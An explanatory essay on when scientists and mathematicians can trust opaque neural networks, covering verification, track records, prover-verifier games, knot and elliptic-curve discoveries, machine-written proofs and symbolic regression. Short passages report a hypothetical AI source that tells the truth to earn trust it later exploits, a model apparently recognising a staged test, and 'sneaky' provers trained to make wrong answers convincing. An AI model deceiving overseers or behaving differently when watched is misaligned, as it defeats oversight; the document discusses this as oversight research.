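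But tests cost time and money, so scientists also need a reason to test one conjecture and not another. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, treat this as a comparison of costs and benefits:

value of pursuing an idea = expected gain in knowledge − expected cost.

Duede holds that a network's accuracy on data kept out of its training is reason enough to follow up its suggestions. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues think this is only part of the justification, because a network can do well on such data by using a shortcut that fails elsewhere. They discuss AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists can't check all of the more than 214 million predictions in its public database, because determining a single shape by experiment can take weeks or months, so they also ask whether a prediction fits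 what they know about similar proteins. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which scientists overrate an idea because a network made it so quick and easy to produce.

A bad source of conjectures wastes money, and if the tests are unreliable, it can also lead scientists to accept false claims. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 candidate drugs, and its test detects 80% of those that work but also passes 5% of those that don't. If 100 of the candidates work, 80 of them pass, along with 45 that don't work, so 64% of the drugs that pass actually work. If only 10 work, 8 of them pass, along with about 50 that don't work, and the figure falls to 14%. So the laboratory needs to know how often its source's candidates work, but not how the source chooses them. It can also repeat the test independently, and in the second case 72% of the drugs that pass twice would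 work.

The tests must also use new data. A network that searches enough measurements will find some patterns that arose by chance, and those patterns will still appear if a scientist tests them on the same measurements.

Another objection concerns what scientists can infer from an accurate network. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers a network that predicts a phenomenon well and comes with a correct explanation of how the network works. Neither the accuracy nor the explanation shows that the phenomenon works in the same way. Similarly, Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well, and anyone could read how it did so, but the planets do not move on Ptolemy's circles.

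*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a related worry, that opaque models limit scientific understanding because it is hard to find out why they gave a particular result and what would have changed it. Duede's argument doesn't remove this worry, because a tested conjecture can be well justified even if nobody understands why it is true.

### Answers that can be checked directly

Some answers are easy to check however hard they were to find. In one mathematical problem, the aim is to collect as many strings of eight digits as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2. No three different strings in the collection may add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In 2023, researchers had a language model write and improve programs that build such collections, and one program produced a collection of 512 strings. The previous record was 496. For any two strings, exactly one third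 string would break the rule, so a checker only has to confirm that it is absent for each of the

512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816

pairs. The check proves that the collection is valid, though not that it is the largest possible. When people can verify an output independently like this, Duede considers opacity "epistemically irrelevant".

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, ask what happens when a check is too long for a person to carry out. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that spent over a month on 1,834 cases. Some philosophers concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental, because belief in the theorem now depended on the reliability of a machine. Tyler Burge disagreed. Mathematicians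 also rely on memory when they use a lemma they proved earlier, and nobody calls that an experiment. Appel and Haken knew exactly what their program did at each step, so Burge thought it had carried out their reasoning for them.

A neural network that classified all 1,834 cases as colourable would not provide the same kind of justification, because nobody would know what reasoning, if any, led to its output. But Duede and Davey argue that if a network writes out a formal proof, however long, and an ordinary program checks each step, people can know the theorem in the same way Appel and Haken knew theirs. People need to understand the checker, but not the network or the whole proof.

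A random check can also be enough if it has a good chance of exposing an error. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, A and B, takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check a claimed product C, one can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong C passes at most half the time. It passes five checks, each with a new random column, at most about 3% of the time.

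*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calls this "verifiability without transparency" and considers what happens when the person checking makes mistakes. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. Suppose someone misjudges one check in 100 and rejects a claim after any failure. A true claim passes five checks 95% of the time. But suppose a conference schedule must meet 200 requirements and fails one. A check of a random requirement has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the failure, so the organiser needs about 600 checks to be 95% sure of finding it. A correct schedule would pass that many checks only about 0.2% of the time.

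### A record of success

The case for believing the retinal networks was how often they had been right, since their outputs came without proof and nobody could confirm them by looking. Burge discusses a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has been right often enough, other people have good inductive grounds to believe the next claim. Duede and Davey accept this, but don't count the resulting belief as mathematical knowledge.

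How much can a clean record support? If a judge's true error rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. It takes 3,000 clean cases to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

This holds only for new cases similar to the old ones. The model that predicted sex from retinal photographs, for example, did worse on photographs taken elsewhere. The cases must also be independent, so 300 X-rays of 30 patients are weaker evidence than 300 X-rays of different patients. Someone must also have known the right answers, which come too late in cases like the transit system.

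The calculation is unreliable if the judge was chosen for its record on the same cases. If 1,000 networks each have an error rate of 1%, about 49 of them will get through 300 cases without a mistake. Anyone who picks one of those 49 and applies the rule to the same 300 cases will conclude that its error rate is probably below 1%, when it is 1%. They need to test the chosen network on new cases.

Some claims also need far more than a low error rate. A network with a 1% error rate would get about 18 of the 1,834 four-colour cases wrong, and the theorem requires every one of them to be colourable. The network would have to judge about 110,000 cases without an error before the rule of three put the expected number of errors among the 1,834 at no more than 0.05. Even that assumes the 1,834 are similar to the cases it has already judged, although Appel and Haken chose them for their role in a proof.

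### Right wherever anyone can check

In a forum discussion about whether HCH could know everything that Ramanujan knew, Christiano said that a careful reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. The reasoner has more to do if the same intuition also suggests things that nobody can check. Then there are two hypotheses to compare. Under G, the source is right in general. Under C, it is right only where people can check. Both predict a perfect record on the checked cases, so by Bayes' rule,

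P(G | record) / P(C | record) = P(G) / P(C).

The record can't change how likely G seems relative to C, however long it grows. If G seemed 20 times as likely as C before the first check, it will still seem 20 times as likely after a million checks.

Christiano thought people could still reasonably trust such a source if G was more plausible from the start. G surely was more plausible for Ramanujan, since nothing suggests his sense for formulas would fail exactly where proofs were out of reach. The difficult case is a source that pursues its own aims and tells the truth to earn trust it will later exploit. An overseer can't detect this from the source's verdicts and so needs to know what is happening inside it. The human simulator in the vault example also fits C, though it has no such plan.

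Dai asked whether this kind of oversight amounts to reverse-engineering the network. If so, and if that makes amplification a constrained way of writing programs by hand, he saw little hope that amplification could compete with ordinary machine learning.

An overseer can also try to make checked cases hard to recognise. Zhu's random audits do this, as long as the system can't tell which answers someone will be able to verify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently recognised a staged test, which suggests that checked cases may be difficult to disguise.

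How a system came to give its reasons also matters if training selected them for being persuasive. Suppose it can produce a convincing argument for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Hearing a convincing argument for a claim should then raise someone's confidence in it only from 50% to 51%. "Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof" cites a 2024 study of fact-checkers who worked faster with a language model's explanations but accepted wrong answers that were convincing. A formal proof that passes a sound checker doesn't have this problem, because the checker rejects invalid steps however persuasive they are.

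### Training models to write checkable solutions

Few questions have a sound checker, so researchers have tried to train one together with the system it checks. In a prover-verifier game, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) judges them. The verifier should accept the prover's correct solutions (completeness), and no prover should be able to make it accept an incorrect one (soundness).

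Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, played this game at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. The verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the known answers.
2. The prover trained in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that did so.
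3. The new solutions went into the verifier's training data for the next round.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but gave five times 9 as 36. By the third round, it used "five times" for Shawna's age as well and got 75. This mistake is harder to spot because every multiplication is correct.

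For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unreadable. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with solutions from before this training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). After the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those from before training, and more of the solutions were correct, but accuracy had risen only about half as much as with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% after the game and 80% after training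 for correctness alone.

The game's results depended on the difference in size between the models. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check.

In another version, the prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. The prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% against verifiers that still had weaknesses. Repeated rounds made the verifiers harder to fool, but a small pilot study with some design flaws found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions.

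Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explaining how the prover reasoned, and their method ignores the latter. They note that the method needs known answers for training and a subject where people can write down their reasons. They give recognising faces as an example of a subject where people can't.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained the first, the solver, only to be correct. The second, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the same answer. In tests with small, older models, the solver alone got 57.0% of problems right, compared with 56.9% after translation and 22.3% for a single prover trained for both aims. The single prover couldn't reason before it wrote its solution, which may account for part of the gap. When the solver is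 wrong, training penalises the translator for making the wrong answer convincing, so this method also needs known answers.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its answer matches the solver's, even if it doesn't follow the solver's reasoning. The translator can therefore write a post hoc explanation, which is enough for someone who wants to check the answer but not for Zhu's auditor.

A trained verifier can also miss mistakes unlike those in its training examples. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes verifiers that work only on reasoning similar to their training examples from stronger ones that reject any faulty argument. The weaker kind can fail when someone uses its feedback to rewrite a bad proof until it passes. "Self-proving models", which "Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof" also discusses, avoid this by training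 the prover against a fixed verifier specified by hand, but this requires someone who knows how to write the verifier.

Other researchers leave both models as they are and let the verifier ask questions. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the strictest version tells the verifier to challenge the least justified part of an answer by default, and to accept the answer only if every part holds up. "Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof" reports simulations of this approach on two sets of very hard questions. Answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Neither those simulations nor Kim and Lee's experiments involved people, so the main evidence that such training helps human checkers is still the 45-second test on grade-school maths.

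## Turning machine-found patterns into theorems and scientific laws

One of Duede's examples is a theorem about knots that began as a conjecture from an opaque network. The network could predict one property of a knot from several others, but it didn't show why they were related. Mathematicians had to find a formula for the relationship. Their first claim about it turned out to be false, and they then proved a better one.

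### From a prediction about knots to a formula

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. To tell knots apart, mathematicians compute invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however the string moves. The signature, written σ, is an integer invariant from algebra. Other invariants come from geometry. For example, the space around most knots has a natural "hyperbolic" geometry, which gives it a definite volume.

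In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between the two kinds of invariant. They trained a small neural network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. On new knots, it got the signature exactly right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. The geometry therefore contained information about the signature, but the network's weights didn't reveal the relationship.

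The researchers then measured how sensitive the network was to each input xᵢ:

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over all the knots,

where L is the network's error on a knot. If a small change in a measurement changes the error a lot, rᵢ is large. Three measurements stood out, and a second network that used only those three did as well as the first.

All three numbers describe a tube around the knot. In hyperbolic geometry, if you thicken the string until it touches itself, then cut the tube's surface open and lay it flat, you get a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, goes once around the tube. One of the numbers is the length of λ. The other two are how far μ leans along λ and how far it extends at right angles to λ, which are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number.

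The mathematicians on the team combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope of a knot K:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|².

The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle, and it moves away from zero as the parallelogram leans. When the researchers plotted the slope against the signature, the points lay close to a straight line, with the signature at about half the slope. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a knot with λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i. Half its slope of −18.6 is −9.3, and its signature is −8.

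A linear formula based on the slope alone was also right 78% of the time. Davies and colleagues conclude that the slope captures everything the network had learned about the signature. Equal accuracy doesn't quite show this, since two methods that are each right on 78% of knots could both be right on as few as 56%. But the mathematicians only needed a formula they could prove something about, not an exact copy of the network.

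### A false conjecture and a corrected theorem

Their first conjecture was that the volume of the space around the knot limits the gap between the slope and twice the signature. In symbols, there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂.

Several large datasets supported the conjecture. The mathematicians then built about 36,000 unusual knots out of braids to look for counterexamples, and they found some.

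The conjecture fails for a family of knots made by giving q full twists to three strands that run in the same direction. Davies and colleagues prove a formula showing that these twists change the slope by about −9q and the signature by about −4q. Twice the signature therefore changes by about −8q, so the gap between it and the slope grows by about 1 with each full twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are, so no choice of constants makes the conjecture true. Such knots are so rare in random samples that millions of examples had not revealed the problem.

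The corrected theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³.

Here inj(K), the injectivity radius, measures roughly how much room there is at the tightest spot outside the tube. It isn't very small for most knots, but heavy twisting makes it small, which loosens the limit in the cases that violated the first conjecture. The researchers' computed examples show that c must be at least 0.234 and suggest that 0.3 may be enough. A second version of the theorem omits the injectivity radius and instead corrects the slope for certain short loops in the space around the knot.

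The proof doesn't mention the network. It constructs a surface whose edge is the knot, shows that the volume and the injectivity radius limit how complicated this surface can be, and applies an older theorem that computes the signature from any such surface.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, examined how much the network had contributed to the project. The table summarizes the steps he lists in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021).

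| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| Choose the signature and about 12 geometric invariants | Mathematicians |
| Compute them for 2.7 million knots | Conventional knot software |
| Show that the geometry predicts the signature | Neural network |
| Narrow the inputs to three | Analysis of the network |
| Define the natural slope | Mathematicians |
| Fit a line relating slope to signature | Ordinary statistics |
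| State the first conjecture and suspect where it fails | Mathematicians |
| Revise the conjecture and prove it | Mathematicians |

Davis thinks ordinary statistics would probably have been enough for the whole project, since only three of the 12 inputs mattered and a simple formula connected them to the signature. *KAN* (2024), a later paper by Ziming Liu and colleagues, supports his view. Its model predicted the signature slightly more accurately than the original network, with only about 200 adjustable numbers instead of hundreds of thousands. But ordinary statistics had been available for decades, and nobody had used it to find this relationship.

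He also objects to the claim that the network guided the mathematicians' intuition. A teacher who wants students to grasp a concept intuitively uses diagrams and familiar examples. The network showed only that a pattern existed and which measurements it depended on. If the mathematicians gained an intuitive understanding of the slope, they got it from their own work.

Davis gives the network more credit for the project's other result, in a branch of algebra called representation theory. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, a certain short polynomial can always be computed from a certain graph, but the graphs, some with 362,880 points, are too large for people to develop an intuition for them. A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients with 63% to 98% accuracy from the whole graph, and with more than 95% accuracy from a part of it that earlier mathematical work had suggested. The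 researchers examined the parts of the graph that most influenced the network's predictions and found that one type of connection appeared there unexpectedly often, although the network's input didn't label the types.

That clue led them to prove that one particular way of splitting each graph gives the polynomial. But they had no method for finding that split from the unlabelled graph. Davies and colleagues checked about 3 million graphs and found that every split of the same kind seemed to give the polynomial. A proof of this would settle the old conjecture, but they didn't have one.

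In mathematics, a pattern can hold for a long time before it breaks. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that goes back to 1853. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Among the primes up to a given number, those that leave 1 do not outnumber those that leave 3 until that number reaches 26,861. Their lead is brief, and the next one comes at 616,841. Mathematicians have proved that infinitely many more follow.

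### Waves in the data on elliptic curves

He and his colleagues tell this story to introduce their own discovery, a pattern in data on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a cubic equation in two variables, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists want to know which fractions solve it. The curve's rank is 0 if it has finitely many such solutions and at least 1 if it has infinitely many. No known method is guaranteed to find the rank of every curve.

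Counting solutions in a simpler setting gives some information about the rank. For a prime p, try every pair of whole numbers x and y from 0 to p − 1, and count the pairs for which the two sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. Add one for an extra solution "at infinity" and call the total #E_p. Then

a_p(E) = p + 1 − #E_p.

The curve above has 16 such pairs for p = 11, so a₁₁ = 12 − 17 = −5. A negative value means more solutions than usual, which number theorists expect to happen more often for curves of higher rank.

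The researchers had been training simple models to predict a curve's rank from its list of a_p values. One model, which only computed weighted sums of the values, told rank 0 from rank 1 with about 96% precision. They also applied principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum that varies most from curve to curve, without any information about rank. *Murmurations of elliptic curves*, the original report, plots the weights from one such analysis of 8,600 curves. *Murmurations of elliptic curves* (2022) also shows how to see the pattern without any machine learning, by averaging a_p over many similar curves:

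m(p) = (1/|S|) Σ a_p(E),

where S is a set of curves with the same rank and similar conductors. The conductor is a whole number that measures how complicated a curve is. In their later account, He and colleagues group curves by whether the rank is even or odd. These are some of their averages for conductors between 200 and 400.

| Prime p | Average a_p, even rank | Average a_p, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
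| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 29 | 0.04 | −0.97 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

Both averages rise and fall in waves as p grows. The last column therefore changes sign, whereas it would stay negative if higher rank simply meant more solutions. The waves keep their shape for larger conductors. After rescaling, the peaks for conductors from 5,000 to 10,000 line up with those for 20,000 to 40,000, although the two sets have no curves in common. The researchers called the waves murmurations, after the shifting flocks of starlings.

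Calculating these averages doesn't require a modern computer. Experts at a 2023 workshop said that mathematicians could have spotted the waves in data from the 1950s. More sophisticated networks can also detect the waves, but the networks' output mostly reflects a quantity that number theorists already knew was related to rank. For this reason, He and colleagues give much of the credit to human choices about how to represent the data and what to average. Thomas Oliver, one of the discoverers, said that machine learning found the oscillations but "only later did we understand them to be the murmurations", according to a University of Westminster (2024) news item.

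### What mathematicians have proved about murmurations

The first proof concerned modular forms, a larger family of objects closely related to elliptic curves. *Murmurations* (Zubrilina, 2023) derives an exact formula for the waves in modular forms whose "level", the counterpart of the conductor, isn't divisible by the square of any prime. *Murmurations in the Depth Aspect for Maass and Modular Forms* (2026) proves a similar result for levels that are powers of a single odd prime.

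Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but only a small fraction of modular forms come from elliptic curves. An average over the whole family of modular forms therefore needn't hold for elliptic curves. Alex Cowan's *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) derives a form of murmurations for elliptic curves, but the argument assumes several unproved conjectures. Nobody knows how to calculate the shape of the waves from Cowan's formula, so researchers can't compare the formula with the data.

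Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, gave the first explicit formula. They order curves by height, which depends on the size of the numbers in the equation, because mathematicians can prove much more about that ordering than about ordering by conductor. For each curve, they average a_p over primes in a range proportional to the conductor, and then average over curves. The formula is a conjecture, but they have proved a related theorem that uses numbers without small prime factors instead of primes, and a smooth weighting instead of a range with sharp ends. They think proving the same result for primes would be very difficult.

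They also compared the formula with data on curves of height up to 2²⁸, about 268 million. The formula fits well, and the fit improves as they include more curves. But the averages for primes lie slightly below the prediction. This bias is unexplained and seems to shrink as the height grows. Curves of rank 2 are a possible cause, but their share rises over the range they tested, which should make the bias grow.

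*Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (Kumar, 2026) strengthens another of their theorems, which averages over all whole numbers instead of primes. Kumar proves that it still holds for much narrower ranges, whose width can shrink almost as fast as X^(−3/10), where X is the limit on the height. The paper began as an undergraduate project at Princeton, and Kumar states in it that he or she used no AI. Four years after machine learning drew attention to the pattern, people had proved closely related theorems, but not the formula for primes or anything about the original averages by conductor.

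### Hundreds of machine-written proofs

Machines helped find patterns in knots and elliptic curves, and people wrote the proofs. In March 2026, He and colleagues still thought mathematics without human mathematicians was a long way off. That September, OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with more than 100 other open problems. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model.

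According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the published results into 372 families, each of which may contain several proofs or consequences of one main result. Most results came from the same fixed procedure, which used on average as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science.

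Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The theorem and its proof are written as code, and a small program at Lean's core checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions by the rules of logic. It rejects a proof with a gap, however plausible the proof looks. Duede and Davey had this kind of check in mind when they argued that people can know a theorem from a network's formal proof without following the whole proof.

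Lean checks the theorem that someone typed in, which may differ from the one they meant. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers, so a familiar-looking formula may have an unexpected meaning. Lean would also accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, since there are no such primes. An author can also add the hard part of a problem as an axiom, although Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but can leave the steps of the proof to Lean.

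Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version soon after the release. If each family has one main result, more than 200 had no Lean version, and only a human reader can check their proofs. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others to correct arguments or clarify conditions. Techno-Science adds that even a formal proof doesn't show that a result is new or important.

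The published manuscripts also don't show how often the model writes a convincing proof that is wrong. OpenAI selected the results it considered significant enough to publish, so 372 families out of 4,000 problems isn't a success rate. An invalid proof can't pass Lean however the results were selected, but the selection does affect how much someone should trust an unformalized proof before reading it.

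When the first reports on OpenAI's release appeared, outside mathematicians had not confirmed its main claims. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI confirmed the results, but also that mathematicians still have to assess them. International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. Checking a major result by hand usually takes months or years.

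How the model found the proofs is also disputed. OpenAI says that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. By contrast, its earlier work on Navier–Stokes used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Engadget quotes Andrew Sutherland, who worked on the murmuration formula, as saying that people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

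Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing costs. OpenAI didn't release the prompts, but it published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families and says it will fund workshops to help mathematicians understand the major results. Understanding a result can take much longer than checking its proof. A mathematician may accept a formal proof on the day it appears and still not know which idea made it work, or whether that idea would help with other problems.

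### Short equations from the parts of a network

Although scientists can't prove a law of nature from axioms, they can try to replace a network's unexplained predictions with an equation short enough to test. Symbolic regression is an automated search for such equations. A typical program starts with random formulas made from variables, constants and operations such as addition and division. It keeps the formulas that fit the data best, alters and combines them, and repeats this many times. When the data are a network's outputs, symbolic regression is a kind of rule extraction that produces an equation instead of a decision tree.

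A long formula can fit almost anything, so the search has to trade error against length. Miles Cranmer and colleagues, in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), list the best formula of each length and score each by how much it improves on the next shorter one:

score = −Δ log(error) / Δ length.

Suppose we are searching for a formula that relates a force to distance, r, and each variable, constant and operation adds one unit to the formula's length. The figures below are invented.

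| Formula | Length | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| c / r | 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| c / (r × r) | 5 | 0.01 | 1.70 |
| c / (r × r) + d × r | 9 | 0.009 | 0.03 |

The last formula has the smallest error, but the third wins because the four extra symbols in the last one gain so little.

The search also becomes much easier if a network first divides the problem into parts. If a relationship has two parts and there are a million candidate formulas for each, searching for both at once means considering up to a trillion combinations, compared with two million formulas when searching for one part at a time.

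Cranmer and colleagues tried this on simulated particles that attract or repel each other. They used a graph neural network, which handles objects and the connections between them. One part of the network computed a short list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. Another part predicted each particle's acceleration from the sum of its messages. Training penalised messages that used more numbers than necessary. As a result, the messages came to encode the forces between particles, and symbolic regression recovered several of the force laws used in the simulations.

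The researchers built a lot of physics into the network before training it. The network had to treat the motion as the result of influences between pairs of particles, use the same rule for every pair, and add the influences together. These assumptions meant that a specific part of the network would represent the force, so a search could look for it there.

They then applied the method to a problem whose answer they didn't know, predicting how densely dark matter is packed in different regions of a simulated universe. To test the formula they found, they withheld the densest regions from the training data. The formula's average error was higher than the network's on data like the training data (0.081 versus 0.063) but lower on the withheld regions (0.089 versus 0.142). However, they had tested the formula only on a simulation.

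### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Pablo Lemos and colleagues used the same approach on the real solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They trained a graph neural network on 30 years of data about the motions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Symbolic regression on the part that computed the forces then gave Newton's law of gravitation,

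F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance. The researchers didn't supply the masses, so the method had to estimate those as well.

They did supply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and third law (two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other). They also assumed that the force law doesn't depend on where the solar system is or which way it faces. The network therefore had to describe the motion in terms of forces between bodies. Only the force's dependence on mass and distance was left to discover, whereas Newton had to find the rest of the framework too.

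Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested what happens without such a framework in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' paths very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, expecting that a model which had learned Newtonian mechanics would adapt easily. The forces it predicted were poor, and symbolic regression on them gave a nonsensical law that contained the sine of one over a sine. On other samples of solar systems, the regression gave different laws. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when it started from the true state of each system.

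A network can forecast a planet's orbit accurately without calculating the force on the planet. A planet moving around a single star follows an ellipse, so the network can fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and use it to predict later ones. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A researcher who saw only the accurate forecasts couldn't tell whether the network had learned something like Kepler's description, something like Newton's explanation, or neither.

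A later experiment suggests that fairly general assumptions can change what a network learns. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues trained transformers to predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. The networks then learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also restricted them to the most recent positions, the networks began to represent forces instead, because those positions covered too little of the orbit to fit a curve. The researchers didn't build in Newton's laws, but the restriction reflects a physicist's assumption that the present state determines what happens next.

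Known laws are good tests of a method, but they can't show whether it can find new ones. Wentao Yu and colleagues (2025) studied dust particles floating in an electrically charged gas, where the forces between two particles aren't equal and opposite. Their model had separate parts for the forces between particles, the influence of the surroundings, and drag. It explained more than 99% of the variation in the particles' accelerations, and two independent estimates of the particles' masses agreed. The forces it learned contradicted common theoretical assumptions, including one about how a particle's charge depends on its size. Other laboratories can test this result with their own particles.

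Searches for equations still often fail. In 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave 239 problems to systems that use language models to propose equations. They had designed the problems so that reciting a well-known formula wouldn't help. The best system found the right equation for 31.5% of them. Some methods also produce equations that fit the data well but have the wrong form, and the error may show up only in data from other conditions.

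### Theorems and laws after their discovery

If the proof of the knot inequality is correct, the inequality holds for every hyperbolic knot, including those nobody has examined. Mathematicians might find a mistake in the proof, but they don't need to keep testing new knots. The proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the idea came from a neural network, a plot or a lucky guess.

A law of nature can't be proved as a theorem can, however many tests it passes. Newton's law of gravitation had passed tests for more than 150 years when astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the law predicts. The difference, which Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained, is about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Over the 30 years of data that Lemos and colleagues used, it comes to about 13 arcseconds. Their search still returned Newton's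 law, as any search that penalizes longer equations probably would, because such a small correction improves the fit too little to outweigh the penalty. A scientist who wants to find where a short law fails has to look for more precise data or more extreme conditions.

An unproved mathematical formula, much like a scientific law, can be contradicted by new data. Sawin and Sutherland's formula for elliptic curves fits the data up to a height of 2²⁸, apart from a small unexplained bias. Until someone proves it, a larger computation could still show that it is wrong.

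## Searching for human-readable hypotheses from the start

Most ways of unpacking a judgment, including symbolic regression, start with a trained network that makes good predictions nobody can explain. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) instead proposes having a computer search from the start for a written hypothesis that people find plausible and that fits the data. People then use the hypothesis to judge new cases. *Imitative Generalisation* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version of this method, which is now commonly known by that paper's title.

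### A husky on grass

Barnes's example is labelling photographs of dogs by breed. Every husky in the labelled photographs happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. The labellers know what dogs are but have never learned what a husky looks like.

Let x be a photograph, y its label and z a set of written instructions for labelling. The search looks for the z that maximises

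log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y|x,z).

Prior(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing any photographs. P(y|x,z) is the probability a person would assign to a photograph's correct label if they accepted the instructions, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs.

Two candidates for z are "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white, it's a husky". Suppose a person following either one would give the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each of 1,000 labelled photographs. The sum is then 1,000 × ln 0.95, or about −51.3, for both, so the photographs don't favor either one. But if people find the wolf description 100 times as plausible, it scores higher by ln 100, or about 4.6, and the search picks it. Someone who follows it will give a husky on grass a 95% chance of being a husky, while someone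 who follows the snow rule will give it 5%. Nothing in particular makes an ordinary network favor the wolf-like dog over the white pixels.

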